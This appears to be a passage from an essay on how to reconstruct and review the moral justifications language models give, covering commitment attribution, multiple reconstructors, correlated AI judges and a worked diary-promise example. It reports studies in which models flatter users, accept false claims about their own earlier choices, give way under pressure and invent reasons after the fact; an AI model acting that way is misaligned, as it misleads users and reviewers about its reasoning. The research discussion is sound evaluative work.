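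They call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as a logical incoherence, which seems too strong. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, and people at any stage can defend either option in his dilemmas. For example, someone might refuse to steal a drug for his dying wife because he fears prison or because he respects everyone's property. So it is unclear what makes a choice low-stage. GPT-5.2's reversal is better evidence of a mismatch, because there the choice conflicted with a principle the model itself had stated.

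Some published "faithfulness" scores don't measure whether a model's stated reasons caused its answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, the score reflects whether a model had a good justification for each switch from one ethical framework to another. The averages were low, at about 0.19 out of 1, but they don't show that the model's real reasons were different from the stated ones. The scores may not measure justification well either, since human annotators approved of the switches in 94% of their judgments.

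### What can a model have meant?

Much advice on reconstructing arguments refers to what the author meant or accepted. Helgesson (2002), for example, argues that critics must consider the author's intentions to identify a text's implicit assumptions. It is unclear what this requires when the author is a language model.

One answer is to look only at public commitments. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that people in a discussion keep track of each other's "commitment stores", running records of what each has said or conceded. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe later described commitments as belonging to a particular person without being psychological states. On this view, a reviewer doesn't need to know what the model believes, if anything. A model that writes "Keeping silent would be a way of deceiving her" is committed to that claim, and the user can fairly object if it later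 writes that keeping silent wouldn't deceive her.

Oswald (2016), in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, also focuses on public commitments. He treats a speaker's commitments as whatever they take for granted in saying something and can't take back without inconsistency, which is why "Laszlo is home but I do not believe that Laszlo is home" sounds so odd. He considers the speaker's sincerity a separate question.

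Unstated premises are harder to attribute to a speaker, because the speaker never put them into words. Oswald says that listeners attribute a commitment when they work out what the speaker meant, so his view relies on more than the public record. He suggests choosing the premise that gives a reader the most useful information for the least mental effort.

Oswald's example is a Swiss tabloid that mocked the actor Ashton Kutcher for giving marriage advice while his wife was filing for divorce. The missing premise could be that people with successful marriages are credible advisers, but then the argument would be fallacious, because someone with a failed marriage might be credible too. The argument is valid if the premise is instead that people with unsuccessful marriages are not credible advisers. Oswald chooses this second premise because the reader is already thinking about a failed marriage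 and will find it easier to process.

Oswald defends this use of the analyst's own intuitions because analysts and speakers have the same mental equipment. An analyst can't assume that a language model has it too. The method can still show what a reasonable user would take the model to be committed to, since models learn from human writing and their sentences usually mean what a reader would expect. But a premise that is easy for a person to process may have played no part in producing the model's answer.

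It is also unclear how long a model's commitments last. People can hold a friend to a principle he defended the day before, but a model often has no record of what it told another user, or the same user last week. GPT-5.2 contradicted its principle about active measures only if both of its answers belong in the same commitment store. A user who saw only one answer would see no inconsistency, but a reviewer assessing the model as an adviser to millions of people has good reason to put both in the same store.

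### Performance and competence

In a *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues argue that good answers with good reasons attached are not enough to show that a model is morally competent. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that recommends honesty because the user seemed to want that answer may perform well, but it isn't showing competence.

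They propose varying the questions to find out whether the model reasoned by the reconstructed argument. Models have probably seen the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so testers need unfamiliar cases. Testers should also change the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question. Finally, they should change both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

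A competent model's answers should change with the relevant facts and not with the others. This is demanding, since Kilov and colleagues found that several models were worse than people at picking out the relevant facts in scenarios that also included irrelevant details. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

With this proposal, testers don't need to see inside the model or even read its trace. Like Ennis's used assumptions, the relevant considerations are part of a hypothesis that explains a pattern of answers. But testers have to decide which details are relevant, and people disagree about that. Some would say that having young children affects whether the sister should hear about the affair, and others would disagree. Haas and colleagues accept that morality varies between cultures and suggest that tests may need to vary too.

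### Judging advice and predicting behaviour

A user deciding whether to take a model's advice can often work from the text alone. The model might advise her to tell her sister something because her sister would want to know. If that is true and a good reason to tell her, it remains a good reason even if the model was only agreeing with the user. Similarly, if a doctor recommends a drug because he likes the sales representative, his motive doesn't change the quality of the trials he cites.

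The cause still matters because it can affect what the text leaves out. Just as a doctor influenced by a sales representative may not mention the cheaper drug, a model that goes along with the user may not mention the reasons for keeping quiet. The user can evaluate the stated premises without knowing where they came from, but she shouldn't assume that the model searched as thoroughly for opposing reasons.

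The text of a justification isn't enough to predict what the model will do in another case. A counselling service that plans to use a model with thousands of clients can't infer from one well-argued reply that the model will apply the same principle to the next client. Explanations make such predictions more accurate, but in Mayne and colleagues' tests they never removed much more than a third of the errors. The service would have to try the model on many related cases and see which differences between them affect its advice.

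Predictions are riskier still when the model has to act instead of advise. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* found that GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but frequently helped when asked to facilitate them. It refused outright in a comparison case where the person had openly malicious intentions. These responses may be consistent, since one can think an act is wrong and also think that adults are entitled to get help with it. But anyone who had reconstructed GPT-5's argument against the act, found it sound, and expected the model to refuse would often have been wrong.

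## How can a review show how much depends on the reconstructor?

If a review contains only one reconstruction and one verdict, readers can't see how much depends on the reconstructor, because they don't know what somebody else would have written. Similarly, a scientific study normally reports one analysis of its data, although another competent analyst might have made different choices. To find out how much these choices matter, some researchers have given many analysts the same data and question.

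### Many analysts, one dataset

In the best-known case, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of the analyses explained little of this variation.

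A single contested question might exaggerate the problem. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, describe a larger project in which at least five people reanalysed the data for one claim from each of 100 published studies. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. But all the reanalysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. Unanimity is less likely when more people take part, so a review that reports how often reconstructors were unanimous should also give the number of reconstructors.

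Language models can do this kind of study much faster. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, and a separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs as invalid. The remaining runs still produced different results, sometimes even in the direction of an effect.

Reconstructors work with texts instead of numbers, and *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research* (Lakens, 2026) describes some closer precedents. Six researchers who independently analysed one focus-group transcript found much the same themes but organised them differently. In another project, people labelling interviews agreed 54% of the time on average, and 96% after discussing their disagreements.

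### Designing the review

Researchers have tried most parts of such a review separately, but nobody seems to have combined them to review a model's moral advice.

A review can have several people or programs reconstruct the same reply without seeing each other's work. Annotation studies do this with people. Betz and Richardson did something similar with a program that reconstructed each text by up to 16 routes. In one route, the program went straight from the text to the argument, while in another it drafted the argument, used the draft to find the reasons in the text, and then reconstructed the argument again.

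The person who reconstructs an argument should not also judge whether it is sound, because someone who dislikes the advice may choose the principle that is easiest to refute. This is only a proposal for moral arguments, but there is related evidence from data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between analysts who read that a hypothesis was plausible and those who read that it was implausible. The difference grew to between 34 and 66 percentage points when they compared the most sceptical instructions with those that openly encouraged a search for supporting results. Reviewers should therefore be especially careful not to tell reconstructors which result they hope for.

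**A review can mark every premise** as *stated* if the text contains it, *implied* if nearly every reader would supply it, or *added* if other premises would have done as well. Square brackets don't separate implied premises from added ones. The AI judge that Ryu and colleagues used for their final comparison drew a similar distinction, accepting a bridging premise only if it was clearly implicit in the text. People will disagree about what is implied, but a review with several reconstructors can count how many of them supplied the premise. The review also needs a mark for softened claims, such as a weakened conclusion. Brun and Betz note Jacquette's point that weakening a conclusion is sometimes more charitable than adding a premise.

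A reviewer can reconstruct the justification twice and judge both versions. The strict version keeps the text's exaggerations and gaps, and the charitable version repairs them where the wording allows. If both are unsound, the reviewer can't have caused the problem by reading too harshly. If only the charitable version is sound, the review should list the repairs. Nobody seems to have tested this way of judging soundness.

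A review can report every verdict and what the differences depend on, as many-analyst studies already do. Bertran and colleagues also recommend publishing the exact prompts, which would let readers check whether the instructions favoured one kind of premise.

### A worked example

Suppose a man promised his dying aunt that he would burn her diaries unread. Her daughter now wants to keep them. He asks a model what to do, and it gives this constructed reply:

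> Burn them. You promised your aunt you would, and she trusted you.

Five reconstructors each write a valid argument that he should burn the diaries. They all include the promise as a stated premise, but differ in what else they include. A reviewer, Leila, then judges the five versions:

| Version | Uses "she trusted you"? | Added premises | Leila's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | You should always keep your promises. | Unsound |
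| B | Yes | You should always keep your promises to people who trusted you. | Unsound |
| C | No | You should keep your promises unless this would seriously harm someone. Burning the diaries would not seriously harm anyone. | Sound |
| D | Yes | You should keep your promises to people who trusted you unless this would seriously harm someone. Burning the diaries would not seriously harm anyone. | Sound |
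| E | Yes | If you promised your aunt you would burn the diaries and she trusted you, you should burn them. | Sound |

Leila rejects the word "always" because she thinks other reasons can outweigh a promise.

She traces the split by comparing versions that differ in only one respect. A and C differ only in whether the principle allows exceptions, as do B and D, and her verdict changes within each pair. Her verdict stays the same between A and B and between C and D, which differ only in whether they mention trust. The split therefore comes from the absolute principle, which the reconstructors of A and B added. If the lists had differed in several ways, Leila could have changed one premise at a time and judged the argument again.

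A reviewer might still overlook a difference that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts' work did not fit their fixed list of choices, and that in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion. She should compare the full lists, not just the features she expected to vary.

The review could report: "Three of five versions were sound. The other two include the premise that promises have no exceptions, which is not in the reply." The second sentence is more useful than the first. Three out of five is a poor estimate of how often reconstructors would produce a version Leila accepts, because with a random sample of only five, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 15% to 95%. The figure also doesn't mean that the model's argument has a 60% chance of being sound.

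A second reviewer, Martin, judges the same five versions. For each one, he says separately whether the conclusion follows and whether each premise is true. He agrees with Leila that all five are valid and that promises have exceptions. But he thinks losing her mother's diaries would seriously harm the daughter, so he rejects C, D and E as well.

Leila and Martin have read the same lists for those three versions and agree that the conclusions follow, so they must disagree about the premises. The separate answers show which ones. If Leila had read only version C, and a third reviewer with exactly her beliefs had read only version A, their verdicts would conflict only because they were judging different arguments.

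Giving everyone the same version doesn't solve this. If Leila and Martin had both read only A, they would both have called it unsound, and the review would have missed their disagreement about the daughter. The review also shouldn't pool their verdicts into "three sound out of ten", because only Leila's depend on the reconstructor.

### Asking the model which version it meant

The man could ask the model whether it meant that promises have no exceptions. This takes little effort and lets the model correct a misreading, but models often agree with what people suggest to them.

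Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with fifteen models. Each model chose the better of two responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot test, one model had chosen response B because it steered the discussion towards a solution. When told it had chosen A, the model praised A for staying focused and called B confusing.

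Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but pressed it to change its mind, the median model gave way 91% of the time. (People are not reliable either. In a similar test with 50 participants, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.)

Models may be less reliable about a reconstruction than they were in the calm version of the test, where their earlier explanations were still in the conversation for them to check. When Wu had them give a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false attributions, and DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% to accepting 51.7%. The reply about the diaries doesn't mention exceptions, so the model would have nothing to check the reconstruction against on that point.

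More recent work also finds that models tend to side with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used posts from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The finished version of SmolLM3, a small open model, affirmed the person's perspective or behaviour in 53% of its replies. Larger models may behave differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that earlier studies found sycophancy varied by model, language and topic, and between "I believe" and "they believe" wordings.

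However, models don't agree with everything. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five older models questions about legal texts. In English, they leaned towards answering "no", usually even when "no" meant agreement. Attribution can matter too. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an answer shown as its own, but not to one attributed to another model. A model might therefore answer "Is this your argument?" and "Is this reconstruction of your argument correct?" differently.

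The model may also have no settled answer to report. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers asked a model to secretly choose one of ten options. Nothing in the conversation fixed a choice, and the model's later answers were spread across all ten. Once it had named an option, its explanations supported that option. When the researchers put a secret choice into the conversation beforehand, the model almost always reported it correctly. So when the man asks about exceptions, the model may be deciding on them for the first time. The comparison isn't exact, because training may give a model a stable view about promises but is unlikely to give it a stable favourite among ten arbitrary options.

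#### A check on the answers

A reviewer can test whether the model's confirmation is evidence that a reconstruction is accurate by offering incompatible reconstructions in separate conversations. Each conversation starts with a copy of the man's question and the model's reply. The reviewer then offers version A, which allows no exceptions to promises, in half of the conversations and version C, which allows exceptions, in the other half. The reviewer asks the same question each time: "Does this match the argument you gave, conflict with it, or go beyond what you wrote?"

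Suppose the model accepts A as a match for the original reply in 16 of 20 conversations and accepts C in 18 of 20. The reply can't have meant both, so at least 16 of the 34 acceptances are wrong. If the model nearly always accepts C and rejects A, its answers are consistent, but it may be accepting C because C is the better argument, regardless of what the reply meant.

Two more reconstructions would help the reviewer interpret the results. One should stay very close to the reply's own words, to show how often the model rejects a reconstruction it should accept. The other should be a good argument that the reply plainly didn't give, for example that burning the diaries would protect the privacy of people named in them. If the model accepts this one, the reviewer should give its confirmations little weight.

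This check seems to be only a proposal, but researchers have used the same design to study moral judgments. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* points out that siding with both users requires inconsistent judgments, so it is especially clear evidence that a model agrees too much.

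### Cost and false agreement

Projects with many human analysts are slow. Silberzahn and colleagues took 20 months, including rounds of feedback and debate. A review of moral advice could be much simpler, but if each reconstruction takes half an hour, making five for each of 100 replies would take 250 hours, not counting the time to judge them. A faster design would make a strict and a charitable reconstruction of every reply, and use five reconstructors only where those two get different verdicts. It should also use five for a random sample of the other replies, because the strict and charitable versions could share a mistake.

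Programs cost far less, and running the same one several times produces some variety. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's data analysis can vary between runs with identical settings, and recommends many runs and models from at least two providers. But several programs may agree because similar training gave them similar habits. If all five added an exception for serious harm to the argument about the diaries, Leila would find all five versions sound, and the review would wrongly suggest that the reconstructor made no difference.

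Studies of AI judges show how large this problem can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed. Kohli counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

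effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. With five judges it is already almost 2, so the last four added very little. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

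*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing the best models from several companies therefore only partly solves the problem of shared errors.

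These figures come from tasks with a reference answer, so they don't directly measure how similar different programs' reconstructions would be. Agreement between programs can also be informative. When Betz and Richardson's program reached the same reconstruction by different routes, the original argument was more likely to be valid, even though all the routes used the same model. But the texts were artificial and had known answers, and a moral justification has no such answer to check against. Reference arguments written by one model wouldn't provide one, since they could reflect the same tendencies as the programs' reconstructions.

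Comparing the programs' reconstructions with people's would be more useful. For a sample of replies, the review could have several people write reconstructions without seeing the programs' versions, and give both sets to the same reviewer. If the people's versions lead to a wider range of verdicts, then comparing only programs understates how much the verdict depends on the reconstructor. The groups need to be large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and Cacean's proposal to treat reconstructors as a sample would help with this.
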